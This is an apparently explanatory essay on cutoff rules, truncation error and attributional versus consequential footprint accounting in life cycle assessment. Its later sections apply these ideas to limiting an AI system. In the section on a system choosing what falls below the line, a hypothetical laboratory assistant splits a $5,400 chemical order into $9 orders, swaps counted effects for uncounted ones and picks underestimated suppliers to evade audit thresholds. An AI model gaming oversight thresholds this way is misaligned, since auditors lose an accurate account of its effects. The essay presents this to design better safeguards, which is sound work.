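A laboratory that records everything passing through its loading bay still has to decide which purchases to trace to their origins. It may buy thousands of items a year, each with its own supply chain, so it has to rely on the cutoffs that the ISO standards allow. Under the late-1990s version that Suh quotes, analysts need not quantify inputs and outputs that "will not significantly change the overall conclusions of the study", but they must state and justify what they leave out. The truncation error is the part of the true total that these omissions leave uncounted.

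### Which flows are small enough to ignore

The standards list three criteria for choosing the inputs to study: mass, energy and environmental relevance. Under a mass criterion, an analyst might ignore any input that weighs less than 1% of the finished product. Corlay and colleagues observe that such thresholds come either from a norm or from somebody's assessment. Under the standards, analysts should also use the other two criteria, because they may miss important inputs if they look only at mass. According to Suh, mass and energy are widely used, while environmental relevance seems harder to apply. A supplier can state an input's weight without any study, but its environmental relevance is roughly what the study is meant to determine.

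Suh has three objections to relying on these criteria. First, neither theory nor data guarantees that an input with little mass or energy does little harm. Second, the energy that runs a process and the materials that assist it add no mass to the product, and services such as insurance have no mass at all. Third, omissions that are negligible individually may be large together. If sixty inputs each cause 0.5% of the total, a 1% cutoff would leave out all of them, and the account would miss 30% of the total.

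A mass criterion can miss large emissions from services. *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results* (Pomponi and Lenzen, 2018) cites a finding that services directly produced only 5% of US emissions but accounted for 38% of the life-cycle emissions from US final consumption. Most of the difference came from what service companies buy.

The Relative Mass-Energy-Economic (RMEE) method adds price to the criteria. The analyst compares each input with the functional unit by mass, energy and economic value, and includes the process behind it if any of the three ratios exceeds a chosen cutoff. With a 5% cutoff, $3 of consulting toward a $50 product would bring the consultancy inside the boundary, even though consulting adds no mass. Using the same cutoff for every product in a comparison is meant to give them similar boundaries. The developers designed the method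 for energy systems, such as ethanol fuel, and Suh reports that they acknowledge nobody has shown it to be valid for air emissions unrelated to energy or combustion. A cheap, light input can still do a lot of harm, and later work found that the method doesn't make an account complete enough to guarantee valid conclusions.

Whatever the criterion, the analyst has to judge an input negligible before collecting the data that would show whether it is. The ISO procedure is meant to address this by having analysts draw an initial boundary, test how sensitive the result is to different processes, add those that matter, and repeat. But a sensitivity test can only vary what is already in the model, so it is weakest for processes that nobody has looked at.

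### How quickly a supply chain fades

Analysts can estimate the truncation error if they have a complete but coarse model of the economy to compare with. The Leontief inverse, which gives the total output needed to meet a demand f, is equal to an endless sum:

x = (I − A)⁻¹f = f + Af + A²f + A³f + …

Af is what direct suppliers produce to meet the demand, A²f is what their suppliers produce, and so on. Each term is a tier. In the invented economy of electricity and computing, the order for $96 of computing breaks down as follows.

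| Tier | Output | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| f | $96.00 of computing | 9.6 kg |
| Af | $38.40 of electricity | 76.8 kg |
| A²f | $3.84 of computing | 0.4 kg |
| A³f | $1.54 of electricity | 3.1 kg |
| All later tiers | $0.22 of both | 0.1 kg |

An analyst who stops after the second upstream tier, A²f, finds 86.8 kg of the true 90 kg and misses less than 4%.

Most real supply chains fade more slowly. Suppose that each tier causes a fraction a of the effect of the one before. If the producer directly causes an effect T, the total is

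T(1 + a + a² + a³ + …) = T/(1 − a).

Stopping after the second upstream tier omits Ta³/(1 − a), which is a fraction a³ of the total. This is 22% for a = 0.6 and 51% for a = 0.8.

Pomponi and Lenzen list the largest eigenvalue of the matrix A for a number of economies. This eigenvalue, which describes how fast the tiers shrink in the long run, can stand in for a. The last column below gives its cube.

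| Economy | Largest eigenvalue | Share omitted after two upstream tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2011 | 0.82 | 55% |
| France, 2011 | 0.77 | 46% |
| United States, 2011 | 0.71 | 36% |
| China, 2005 | 0.67 | 30% |
| India, 2006 | 0.52 | 14% |
| Rwanda, 2011 | 0.39 | 6% |

These percentages are only rough, because a product's first few tiers rarely shrink at a steady rate. The invented economy's eigenvalue of 0.2 would suggest an omission of 0.8%, but the actual omission is more than four times as high because nearly all the emissions come from electricity, which appears only in every other tier.

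Studies that use detailed tables find errors of similar size. *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories* (Lenzen, 2000) put the truncation error of conventional inventories at up to about 50%, depending on the product. Suh reports an analysis of energy use in 135 Australian industries, in which omitting everything beyond the second upstream tier left out more than half the total for 31% of the industries. If the ratio of each tier to the one before were a constant a, an omission that large would require a to be at least 0.79. Suh concedes that it is a strong assumption that conventional studies never go past the second tier.

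Tracing more tiers by hand soon becomes impossible. Lenzen's *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI* puts about 100 suppliers in the first tier and about 10,000 supply chains in the second, and a study that covered all 10,000 would still usually be only 50–80% complete. At the same rate of growth, the third tier would have a million chains. If *a* is 0.8, an analyst would need to cover thirteen upstream tiers to bring the truncation error below 5%.

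The error also differs between products. Lenzen found that electricity generation was acceptably complete after the first 100 suppliers, because most of its energy use happens at the power station, while the other systems shown were still less than 80% complete after 10,000 chains. The same cutoff could therefore leave out much more of a plastic bottle's footprint than a glass bottle's, or the reverse. Agez, Majeau-Bettez and colleagues (2020), in *Lifting the veil on the correction of double counting incidents*, accept that omissions largely cancel when two products have similar supply chains. If the supply chains differ, the omissions can reverse which product looks better. When the laboratory assistant chooses between plans by footprint, a uniform cutoff favours the plan whose effects lie further up the supply chain.

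Making a cutoff stricter, for example 0.1% instead of 1%, may not reduce truncation error much. Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018), in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*, tested different cutoffs on the same input-output data and found that stricter ones had only a limited influence on the error. *Many a mickle makes a muckle*, an earlier summary of the research by Ward, Minx and colleagues, reports carbon dioxide results from a model of the United States with over 400 sectors. Leaving out particular sectors produced errors of up to 20%, while varying the threshold rule raised the estimated errors by 10 percentage points on average.

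Part of the explanation may be that a stricter cutoff can't add service companies that are missing from the database. Another may be that individual supply chains contribute so little. If a is 0.8, the third upstream tier causes about 10% of the total, but if that tier contains a million chains, each causes on average one ten-millionth of the total. Cutoffs of 1% and 0.1% would both exclude nearly all of them. Ward and colleagues also found that estimates of truncation error depend heavily on how the analyst models it, so the range of 20–50% that Agez and colleagues give as typical is uncertain.

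### Filling the gap with averages

In hybrid LCA, analysts use detailed data on individual processes where they have them and estimate the rest from an input-output table. Suppose an inventory for an electric car includes steel and electricity but no computer services. The analyst can look up how much the average vehicle maker spends on computer services per dollar of output and add a corresponding amount. Agez and colleagues describe a two-step process in which the analyst adds all the sector's average inputs and then removes those the inventory already covers, so that the steel isn't counted twice.

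Suh describes a study that estimated the impacts left out of an inventory for linoleum flooring. The original inventory was quite detailed, with 174 processes, but it omitted the production of pesticides, fertiliser, many additives, solvents, adhesives and capital goods. Suh and a colleague used the cost of these inputs to connect them to an American input-output table with data on 1,170 kinds of emission. Most categories of impact rose by about 20%, but harm to life on land from toxic substances rose by 75%. The original inventory had therefore missed over two-fifths of this harm, though it could have seemed nearly complete for other kinds.

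The study also calculated the impacts from the input-output table alone, treating the linoleum as "miscellaneous flooring material". The results averaged only 3% above those of the original inventory across all impact categories, but individual categories ranged from 80% below to 125% above. Because the table groups linoleum with other floorings, it provides little information about linoleum itself.

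Lenzen found that individual entries in the Australian tables were mostly uncertain by 20–80%, but the totals for energy were uncertain by only about 10–20% because the errors partly offset each other. Truncation errors don't cancel in this way, because leaving out a harmful process can only lower the total. The usual error bars don't show truncation either. *Uncertainty Implications of Hybrid Approach in LCA* added the inputs that an existing study had left out. This raised the study's average greenhouse gas emissions by 38%, while the standard deviation stayed at 3–4% of the result.

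Researchers disagree about whether hybrid LCA is generally more accurate. In *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*, Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017) invented a small economy that grows corn and wheat, generates energy, builds machines and makes popcorn, so they knew the true footprint of a kilogram of popcorn, 3.55 kg of carbon dioxide. An inventory that left out corn gave 2.36 kg, an error of 33.7%. They then filled the gap with the average for an agricultural sector that combined corn with wheat. In their example, wheat emits five times as much per dollar as corn, so the average greatly overstated corn's emissions. The hybrid estimate was 5.87 kg, an error of 65.3%. When they gave wheat the same emissions per kilogram as corn, the hybrid estimate became more accurate than the one that left out corn.

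Pomponi and Lenzen accept that this proves the point in principle but argue that the example is unlike any real economy. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.12, less than a third of Rwanda's, so contributions shrink unusually fast along its supply chains and truncation causes little error. By contrast, a simple model of bicycle production based on ecoinvent, a widely used database of industrial processes, has a value of 0.72. They also point out that real tables divide a national economy into roughly 50 to 500 sectors, and that analysts can split up a sector whose products differ too much.

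They then revised the popcorn economy, for instance by running its energy system largely on fuel made from corn, and raised the eigenvalue to 0.67. By their figures, truncation now causes an error of 70.8%, slightly more than the 70.0% from merging corn with wheat. But these percentages don't match the emission totals in their accepted manuscript. Against a true total of 8.78 kg, the truncated estimate of 2.35 kg would be off by 73% and the merged estimate of 15.93 kg by 81%. The eigenvalues of real economies are therefore stronger evidence for their case than the revised example. Those eigenvalues show that large truncation errors are common, but not that the average used to fill a particular gap will resemble what is missing.

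The eigenvalue might also help detect omissions. Pomponi and Lenzen suggest that a value of 0.2 or less indicates either a very simplified system or one with missing inputs. They mention a model of New Zealand dairy manufacturing with a value of 0.197, which records flows of mass and so leaves out electricity, transport, accounting and insurance. An auditor who saw hardly any connections between suppliers in a purchasing account would have reason to ask what was missing, even without knowing which suppliers to look for.

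Hybrid accounts have gaps too. Agez, Muller and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting remaining truncations in hybrid life cycle assessment database compilation*, started from databases in which software had already filled gaps for thousands of processes, and found three sources of remaining error:

- **Capital goods.** Input-output tables normally record a new factory as a final purchase and not as an input to what the factory makes. Producing capital goods caused 24% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2007.
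- **Prices.** The software needs a price to convert dollars into kilograms, and almost 1,000 processes had no reliable one. For these, Agez and colleagues used another quantity, such as the cement that goes into a house, to estimate the missing inputs.
- **Pollutants.** The global input-output table they used covered 35 emissions, compared with about 700 in ecoinvent. They added 1,766 more, based on American data.

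After these corrections, the median process scored 6–50% higher than in the original ecoinvent in ten of the thirteen impact categories. The median increase for land occupation was 202%. Agez and colleagues trace much of this increase to hotels and restaurants that serve companies, because growing the food takes land. The corrections would hardly change a study of potatoes, which already includes the farmland, but without them a study of coal power would miss most of its land use. As with the lunchroom ammonia in the German car study, how much of this increase is a truncation error depends on whether business meals belong in a product's account. Some processes' scores rose by thousands of percent, which Agez and colleagues regard as failures of their automated method.

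### Applying a threshold to an AI system

A specification for an AI system also needs a way to disregard trivial effects, or auditors would have to investigate every one. Mateusz draws the line by type of work. For an assistant built into a computer's operating system, routine low-risk jobs such as cleaning up folders may need few safety measures, while riskier jobs need progressively more. But the assistant that deletes all the files in OpenAI's example is doing nearly the same job as cleaning up folders, so a small task can do large damage, just as a small mass of material can.

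A threshold based on harm itself would avoid this problem, but it would be hard to apply for the same reason as ISO's criterion of environmental relevance. Bounded AI is supposed to rule out "unacceptable damage", a term Mateusz deliberately leaves vague. Someone who could already tell which actions cause such damage would have little need for a cutoff.

To know whether a threshold is safe, designers need to estimate the effects that nobody examined, which they can do for purchases. Suh describes an approach in which analysts subtract a process's known inputs and the value it adds from the value of its output. The remainder is the cost of the unknown inputs, which an expert assigns to one or more sectors. For the laboratory assistant, auditors could start from its total spending. If it spent $50,000 and they traced $42,000, they would multiply the remaining $8,000 by the relevant sectors'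 average emissions per dollar. At 0.5 kg of carbon dioxide per dollar, the untraced purchases would come to 4 tonnes.

No such table exists for the effects of messages, advice or software. National statisticians collect data on what vehicle makers buy from steelworks, but not on what happens after an average email. If auditors ignore emails below a certain length, they can't check what they missed against a coarse but complete account.

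Cutoffs are reasonable in LCA partly because contributions shrink along a supply chain, but many of these effects don't have to shrink. A business can't survive for long if its inputs cost more than its output sells for, so each dollar of sales leads to less than a dollar of purchases from suppliers, which keeps *a* below 1. An effect that reproduces has no such limit. If everyone who believes a false claim persuades 1.1 other people, each tier is larger than the one before, and the sum keeps growing until there is no one left to persuade. The self-replicating machines in Arbital's example of painting cars pink are a more extreme case. A machine that weighs a millionth of a gram would fall below any sensible mass cutoff on the day of its release, but if it and its copies doubled in number every day, they would weigh more than a tonne after 40 days.

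### When the system can choose what falls below the line

An AI system under a limit may look for gaps in the account. Arbital calls one form of this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If designers add a measure of impact that rules out the AI's preferred plan, the AI may choose a very similar plan that doesn't count because of a gap in the definition. Arbital's argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how often this would happen.

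An assistant can get around a threshold by splitting a large purchase into small ones. Suppose auditors ignore purchases below $10, and the assistant wants $5,400 worth of a chemical that they would question. It can place 600 orders of $9 each, and lowering the threshold to $1 would only mean more orders. The assistant need not intend to deceive anyone, because if large orders reduce its score and small ones don't, optimisation favours small ones. The account then omits the chemical's effects, even though they are the same as if it had been bought in one order.

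Alternatively, the assistant could replace effects that count with others that don't. If the account covers solvent but not technicians' time, a plan that saves a litre of solvent by keeping three people at work all night looks like an improvement. A supply-chain account misses whatever analysts didn't reach, but what an optimiser's account misses also depends on the cutoff rule, because the rule determines which uncounted effects are worth substituting for counted ones. The 20–50% range from product studies therefore gives little indication of how much an AI system's account would miss.

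Averages become less reliable as well. The errors in an input-output table partly cancel because buyers don't choose suppliers based on those errors. An assistant looking for the plan with the lowest estimated footprint would tend to choose suppliers whose emissions are underestimated. Suppose ten suppliers all have true emissions of 100 kg per order, but the estimates range from 60 kg to 140 kg. The average estimate may be correct, but the assistant picks the supplier at 60 kg, so its account is 40% too low. If it repeats this choice over thousands of orders, the errors add up instead of cancelling.

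Arbital proposes a more modest use of an impact measure: having the system list its large impacts in order of size so that people can ask about them. The threshold then limits what the list shows rather than what the system may do. Splitting a plan into small steps would defeat this too, unless the list treats all the steps as one item, so that the 600 orders appear as a single purchase of $5,400. But this requires identifying which actions belong to the same plan, and an assistant that buys gloves, solvent and chemicals every day could spread the orders among many unrelated ones.

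### Capping the sum of omissions

A cap on the total of all small effects needs no judgment about which actions belong together. If eᵢ is the size of effect i, t is the threshold and C is the cap, the rule is that

the sum of all eᵢ smaller than t must not exceed C.

With a threshold of $10 and a cap of $100 a month, the assistant can place eleven of its $9 orders without investigation. The twelfth would bring the sum to $108, so auditors would have to investigate it as they would a large order. Splitting a purchase no longer helps, because the pieces add up to the same amount.

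The cap on omissions should be a fixed amount, not a percentage of the total footprint. A rule that allows omissions of up to 5% of the total requires an estimate of that total, including everything nobody examined. It also lets the assistant raise its own allowance. If the assistant buys $10,000 of ordinary supplies that auditors count, it can make roughly another $500 of uncounted purchases.

A cutoff limits how much auditors investigate, but they still have to record every small effect in order to add them up. Recording a price takes far less work than tracing a product through its supply chain. A payment system can add up thousands of orders automatically, leaving people to investigate the large ones.

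The untraced part of a supply chain can go into the sum too. If the last traced tier causes an effect L, and each later tier causes at most a fraction a of the one before, then everything beyond it causes at most

La/(1 − a).

If the last traced tier is 10 kg and each later tier is at most a = 0.8 times the one before it, the remainder is at most 40 kg. Auditors should choose a cautiously high value of a, since Lenzen found considerable variation between sectors even in the second and third tiers. If a could be 0.9, the bound rises to 90 kg.

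The cap has to cover every way the assistant could multiply its allowance. If the $100 limit resets each month, the assistant can leave $1,200 of purchases uninvestigated in a year by spreading them out. Ten copies of the assistant with separate limits could leave $12,000. The designers could set one yearly or lifetime limit for all copies together, and count orders that contractors place on the assistant's behalf toward it.

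A harder problem is that products differ in how much harm they cause per dollar. Suppose the designers can tolerate 50 kg of untraced emissions. If ordinary laboratory supplies cause 0.5 kg per dollar, a $100 cap would keep purchases of those supplies within the limit. But if the worst product on the market causes 5 kg per dollar, an assistant that spent the $100 on it would cause 500 kg. To be sure of staying within 50 kg, the designers have to base the cap on the worst product and set it at $10. They could raise it to $50 by restricting small purchases to an approved catalogue in which nothing causes more than 1 kg per dollar. Mateusz similarly suggests steering the assistant's research toward drugs like those people have already tested.

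With a catalogue, the cap solves the splitting problem for emissions, and designers could do the same for any other effect with a known maximum per dollar or per kilogram. The cap doesn't limit effects that have no recorded amount. If the account has no entry for persuasion, a thousand persuasive emails add zero to the total, and the cap never applies. Counting each email as one unit would limit how many the assistant sends but not what a single email can do. For effects that can reproduce or that nobody knows how to bound, the specification would have to reverse the usual cutoff and require approval before the first one, however small it looks.

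## Counting a share or counting a change: attributional and consequential accounting

Two analysts can agree on the boundary and the cutoff, work from the same records, and still report different footprints. Suppose the laboratory uses 1,000 kWh of electricity from a grid that emits an average of 300 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. One analyst multiplies the two numbers and reports 300 kg. The other finds that the grid operator meets extra demand by increasing output from a gas power station that emits 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, and reports 450 kg.

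Neither analyst has made a mistake. The first used attributional accounting, which estimates how much of the world's existing emissions belongs to a system. The second used consequential accounting, which estimates how a decision, here the use of the electricity, changes the world's emissions. *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Ekvall, 2020) dates the distinction to the early 1990s. Practitioners had adopted it by the end of that decade, partly to settle arguments about which data to use.

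An attributional study uses average data, meaning a production system's total emissions divided by its total output. A consequential study ideally uses marginal data, which describe the effect of producing one unit more or less. For a change big enough to alter how the whole system runs, such as a national switch to electric cars, Ekvall recommends incremental data, which describe the effect of a change of that size. These distinctions didn't matter in the input-output calculation for the invented economy of electricity and computing, because with fixed recipes an extra dollar of output caused the same emissions as the average dollar.

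### Why shares add up and changes may not

Suppose a grid has three customers who each use 1,000 kWh. A hydroelectric dam always runs at full capacity and supplies 1,000 kWh with no emissions. A gas-fired power plant supplies the other 2,000 kWh and emits 450 grams per kWh. Total emissions are therefore 900 kg, an average of 300 grams per kWh.

| Customer | Share of emissions | Fall in emissions if only this customer stops |
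|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 300 kg | 450 kg |
| Bakery | 300 kg | 450 kg |
| School | 300 kg | 450 kg |
| Sum | 900 kg | 1,350 kg |

The shares add up to the 900 kg that the gas station emits. The changes add up to 1,350 kg, because each customer's figure assumes that the other two keep using the dam. If all three stopped using electricity, emissions would fall by 900 kg, or 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the incremental figure for the whole grid equals the average. Ekvall makes the same point about a decision-maker who can shut down or replace an entire production system.

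The sum can also be too low, as with Arbital's two AIs that are each ready to take over the other's task.

The choice between limiting shares and limiting changes matters when several systems are limited at once. If ten AI systems each have a limit of 100 kg on their share, together they can account for at most 1,000 kg. Limiting the change each system causes to 100 kg does not guarantee that combined maximum. Some accountants also require the shares in an inventory to add up to the total. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026), a draft from an organisation that writes widely used standards for corporate emissions accounts, cites a definition with this requirement.

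Shares add up only if everyone divides the same total by the same rule, and the rule for electricity isn't obvious. A user in Sweden could take the average for Sweden, for the Nordic electricity market or for northern Europe, and Ekvall finds arguments for each. Denmark doesn't have a single synchronised grid, since Jutland's is synchronised with continental Europe and Zealand's with the rest of Scandinavia. The average also depends on whether the analyst counts the electricity produced in an area or the electricity used there, which includes imports.

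### Finding the supplier that responds

To find the marginal data, a consequential analyst has to work out which companies will produce more or less because of the decision. These are often not the buyer's direct suppliers. The Danish EPA's *Geographical, technological and temporal delimitations in LCA* (2004), a guideline by the LCA researcher Bo Weidema, sets out a five-step procedure. Its running example is a manufacturer that redesigns an office chair and so changes how much steel it buys.

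1. The analyst decides how large the change is and how long it lasts. One manufacturer's redesign is small, but it lasts long enough to affect investment in steelworks.
2. The analyst identifies the market. The chair maker has no special ties to one steelworks, and the guideline treats Europe as a fairly closed market for steel.
3. The analyst looks at the trend. European steel production was stagnating but not falling faster than old equipment wears out, so companies were still investing in new capacity. The affected steelworks should therefore be among the most competitive.
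4. The analyst excludes producers that can't respond. Electric arc furnaces melt scrap, and the supply of scrap is limited, so extra demand for steel can't make them produce more.
5. Among the remaining producers, the analyst chooses the one most sensitive to demand. For the chair, this is a modern basic oxygen furnace, which makes steel mainly from iron ore.

By this reasoning, making a chair entirely from recycled steel can have the same consequences as making it from ore-based steel. If the chair maker buys more recycled steel, another buyer has to do without it and uses ore-based steel instead. An attributional analyst who knew the supplier would use data from the supplier's own furnace, and the chair would look much cleaner.

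The third step can reverse the result. When a market is shrinking quickly, an extra order keeps an old plant open instead of helping to pay for a new one. For Europe between 2000 and 2010, the guideline therefore assumes by default that old plants using mercury would meet any extra demand for chlorine, whose market was in decline.

An analyst can't dismiss a purchase just because it is a small part of the market, since even a very small purchase can contribute to an investment decision. Ekvall gives the example of the lighting in a single house. It will almost certainly not cause anyone to build a power station, but there is a tiny chance that it will tip the decision, which would have an enormous effect. Multiplying the small probability by the large outcome gives an expected change of 1 kWh of yearly capacity for each extra kWh of yearly use.

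The procedure relies on strong assumptions to identify a single technology. It assumes that producers are either completely flexible or completely fixed, that markets don't affect one another, and that investors care only about costs. Ekvall calls it a structured way to arrive at an assumption about marginal effects, rather than a way to identify the actual ones. More elaborate models don't necessarily identify them any better. In simulations of Swedish electricity, the marginal effects varied greatly with assumptions about future fuel prices and government policy, which nobody can predict well.

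### When supply cannot grow

Sometimes the fourth step excludes every producer. According to the Danish EPA, extra demand then reduces the supply to whichever other customer is most sensitive to losing it. The consequential analyst therefore has to follow that customer instead of a supplier.

By-products often work this way. A steelworks gives off heat that nearby buildings can use, but nobody makes more steel to sell more heat. Suppose it gives off 100 MWh, of which the town's heating network takes 60 MWh and cooling equipment removes the other 40 MWh. A greenhouse that starts using 10 MWh takes heat from no other user and reduces the cooling needed. But if the network was already taking all 100 MWh, the greenhouse's 10 MWh would come out of the network's supply, and the network might burn gas to replace it. Ekvall's rule is to count the replacement gas in the greenhouse's account and leave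 out the steelworks, because its operation hasn't changed.

An attributional analyst would give the greenhouse a share of the steelworks' emissions, or none if the chosen method assigned them all to the steel. The result would be the same whether or not the network lost its heat.

For the same reason, cutoffs are harder to justify in a consequential study. Ekvall warns that changing a process with small emissions of its own may have important consequences elsewhere, even if an attributional analyst could safely ignore that process.

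### Corn ethanol and the land it displaces

Good farmland is also limited, which made corn ethanol a famous test of consequential accounting. An attributional account of ethanol includes the cornfield, the fertiliser and the distillery, but not what happens to the people and animals that would otherwise have eaten the corn. When distillers buy more corn, the price rises, and farmers elsewhere may clear forest or grassland to grow more food, which releases carbon from plants and soil. Researchers call this indirect land-use change. An analyst who follows the ethanol's supply chain won't find it, because the newly cleared land supplies nothing to the distillery.

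Timothy Searchinger and colleagues estimated the effect in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases Through Emissions from Land-Use Change* (2008), using a worldwide model of agriculture. Corn ethanol's emissions were about 20% lower than gasoline's when land-use change was excluded, but nearly twice as high over 30 years when it was included. The fuel would need 167 years to make up for the carbon released by clearing land.

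Later estimates varied widely. Searchinger and colleagues had attributed about 104 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule of ethanol to land-use change. In 2010, Thomas Hertel and colleagues put it at 27 grams, after allowing for how farmers and consumers respond to higher prices and for the animal feed that distilleries produce alongside ethanol. That same year, Richard Plevin and colleagues gave a range of 10 to 340 grams.

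The range is wide enough to change the conclusion. In Searchinger's figures, ethanol's supply chain emits about 18 grams less per megajoule than gasoline's. Adding 10 grams for land-use change leaves ethanol slightly better than gasoline, adding 27 grams makes it somewhat worse, and adding 340 grams brings its emissions to more than four times gasoline's.

Better data on crop yields or soil carbon might reduce some of this uncertainty. But Ekvall doubts that consequential studies get steadily closer to a final answer as analysts refine them. Refining an attributional study adds detail to an existing supply chain, and the result converges, whereas refining a consequential study adds more causes and effects, any one of which may reverse the result. For example, adding the price of corn to the ethanol model reverses its result.

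The wide range still doesn't make the attributional figure a safer guide to ethanol policy. Leaving out land-use change amounts to counting it as zero, which is below even the lowest estimate in Plevin's range. GHG Protocol's standard for the land sector now includes a category for this problem in company accounts, called "land carbon leakage", which covers cases where a company's actions push food production onto land outside its operations and value chain.

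### Certificates that move shares around

Attributional accounts can mislead even when nobody has left anything out. A renewable energy certificate gives its owner the right to claim a certain amount of renewable electricity, and producers can sell it separately from the electricity. In the three-customer grid, the laboratory could buy certificates for the dam's entire 1,000 kWh and report emissions of zero. The bakery and the school would then have to base their reports on the residual mix, the electricity that nobody has claimed. That electricity comes entirely from gas, so each would report 450 kg. The shares still add up to 900 kg, and the gas power station burns as much gas as before. If the bakery and the school went on using the grid average, the three reports would add up to only 600 kg, leaving 300 kg of emissions unreported.

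Since 2015, the GHG Protocol has required companies with electricity contracts to report their electricity emissions in two ways, both attributional. The location-based method uses the local grid's average emissions rate, while the market-based method uses the rates specified in the company's contracts and certificates.

Anders Bjørn and colleagues examined the market-based figures of 115 companies whose climate targets had been certified by the Science Based Targets initiative, a partnership of nonprofits. Between 2015 and 2019, the share of the companies' purchased energy covered by renewable energy certificates rose from 8% to 27%, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. The companies reported a 31% cut in emissions from purchased energy, about two-thirds of it from certificates, according to University of Edinburgh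 Business School's *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022). Accounting Today's *Companies’ climate goals in jeopardy from flawed energy credits* reports that the cut was 10% without the certificates. Bjørn and colleagues calculated that if companies kept using certificates this way, 42% of the cuts they had pledged would not reduce actual emissions.

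This conclusion depends on the consequential claim that buying certificates is unlikely to increase renewable generation. The Danish EPA guideline had already proposed in 2004 that "green electricity" should earn credit only if the purchase is expected to increase green capacity. But it added that the increase may come years later, or indirectly, if unmet demand persuades politicians to act. A certificate with no visible effect this year may therefore have some effect eventually, though that would be hard to prove.

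Companies have continued to buy them. Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, found that 206 companies had more than doubled their purchases between their base year, typically 2019, and 2022. They tested rules that would accept only certificates from nearby plants, newer plants or long-term purchase agreements. Under these rules, up to half of the companies would fall behind on their targets.

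The same thing could happen with a limit on an AI system's share of some resource. If the rule assigns use by contract, the laboratory assistant could pay another user to put its bench time under that user's name. Its share would fall while the bench did the same work.

### The dispute over which mode to use

The 2014 paper *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate-Change Mitigation Benefits Misleads Policy Makers*, by Plevin, Mark Delucchi and Felix Creutzig, criticized a common use of attributional results. An analyst would find that a biofuel's footprint was, say, 20% smaller than gasoline's and conclude that switching fuels would cut emissions by 20%. That follows only if each unit of biofuel replaces exactly one unit of gasoline and nothing else changes. Plevin and colleagues considered consequential LCA better in concept, but accepted that its results depend on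 scenarios and that even the best studies can't give definitive estimates of what will happen.

Suh and Yi Yang replied in *On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA* (2014) that Plevin and colleagues had compared attributional studies as analysts carry them out with idealized consequential ones. Real consequential studies also rely on simplified models and old data, so they might predict a policy's effects no better than attributional ones, and their advocates would have to demonstrate their accuracy case by case. Bruce Dale and Seungdo Kim asked in the title of another reply whether anyone can test consequential predictions in the real world. Such tests are difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. Analysts can compare a forecast of corn prices with the prices that followed, but they can't measure how much forest would have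 survived without ethanol.

These objections cast doubt on the accuracy of consequential results, but an attributional result still doesn't answer the question policymakers are asking. Ekvall reaches a similar position by comparing the two modes on five criteria. He rates consequential studies as more accurate, roughly speaking, and attributional studies as better on the other four criteria, including cost and resistance to abuse. Different assumptions can change a consequential study's result from harm to benefit, so anyone who wants to block or defend a decision has more room to choose convenient ones.

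He also describes how people can abuse a finished attributional study by presenting it as a basis for a decision. Norway and Sweden generate little electricity from fossil fuels, so efficient appliances may appear to make little difference in an attributional study there. A consequential study would be unlikely to give that result, because the electricity saved could replace fossil power elsewhere on the connected grid.

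Part of the disagreement is moral. *Attributional or consequential Life Cycle Assessment: A matter of social responsibility* (Weidema and colleagues, 2018) links the choice of mode to whether a company should answer for the activities in its own value chain or for whatever changes because of its decisions. Ekvall notes that managers may resist the second view because it makes them answer for events to which they have no contractual or physical connection. The distillery owner, for example, had no such connection to the farmer who cleared the forest. *Controversy and consensus* (Woods-Robinson, Abeynayaka and colleagues, 2025) still lists the validity of the two modes among the prominent disagreements in LCA.

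### Keeping two sets of books

Standard setters are moving toward using both modes without mixing them. GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* (2025) proposed that companies separate the measurement of their physical emissions from the recognition of what they do to reduce emissions. GHG Protocol's white paper of March 2026 takes up the idea and considers four statements:

- a physical inventory, which assigns emissions by physical flows of goods and energy
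- a market-based inventory, which assigns them by contracts
- an impact statement, which estimates how the company's actions changed global emissions
- a set of indicators in other units, such as the money spent on climate projects

The two inventories are attributional and the impact statement is consequential. Under this structure, a company that pays to protect a forest could report the emissions it believes it prevented, but it couldn't subtract them from its own emissions. Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, generally supports the separation for this reason, although it says multiple statements make reporting more complex. GHG Protocol hasn't decided which of the new statements to require, and plans a formal consultation on a complete draft in 2027.

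GHG Protocol's revision of the rules for purchased electricity, which remain attributional, has met more opposition. The proposal would make large companies match their certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and buy them from plants that could plausibly deliver the power. A company could no longer cover its use at midnight with solar power from noon. The *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries and low support for both requirements as proposed. Many respondents thought a method based on contracts needs no physical link to the power station. Others wanted claims to lead to new clean capacity, and some suggested accepting only newer projects.

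The second group wants an attributional method to produce a consequential result. Hourly matching would make a company's share more realistic, but in the three-customer grid, the laboratory could match its electricity use to the dam's output in every hour without reducing emissions. In July 2026, GHG Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches reflecting the different views. The organisation planned at the time to hold a second consultation later in the year and expected to publish the new standard in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026).

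ISO and GHG Protocol agreed in September 2025 to combine their main greenhouse gas standards, and are also writing a joint standard for product carbon footprints. XBRL International's *ISO and GHG Protocol advance joint product-level GHG accounting standard* (2026) reports that the two organizations announced the working group's members in February 2026, after more than 450 people from 50 countries had applied.

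### An AI agent in a full laboratory

Suppose the laboratory's automated test bench runs 100 hours a week, uses 5 kWh an hour and is always fully booked. The assistant, working as an agent, books 10 hours itself to test drug candidates. A hospital team loses those hours and tests a new antibiotic three weeks late.

| | Attributional account | Consequential account |
|---|---|---|
| Bench time | 10 of 100 hours | No change in the total |
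| Electricity | 50 kWh | No change, if the hospital's tests would have used as much |
| Antibiotic test | Not included | Three weeks late |

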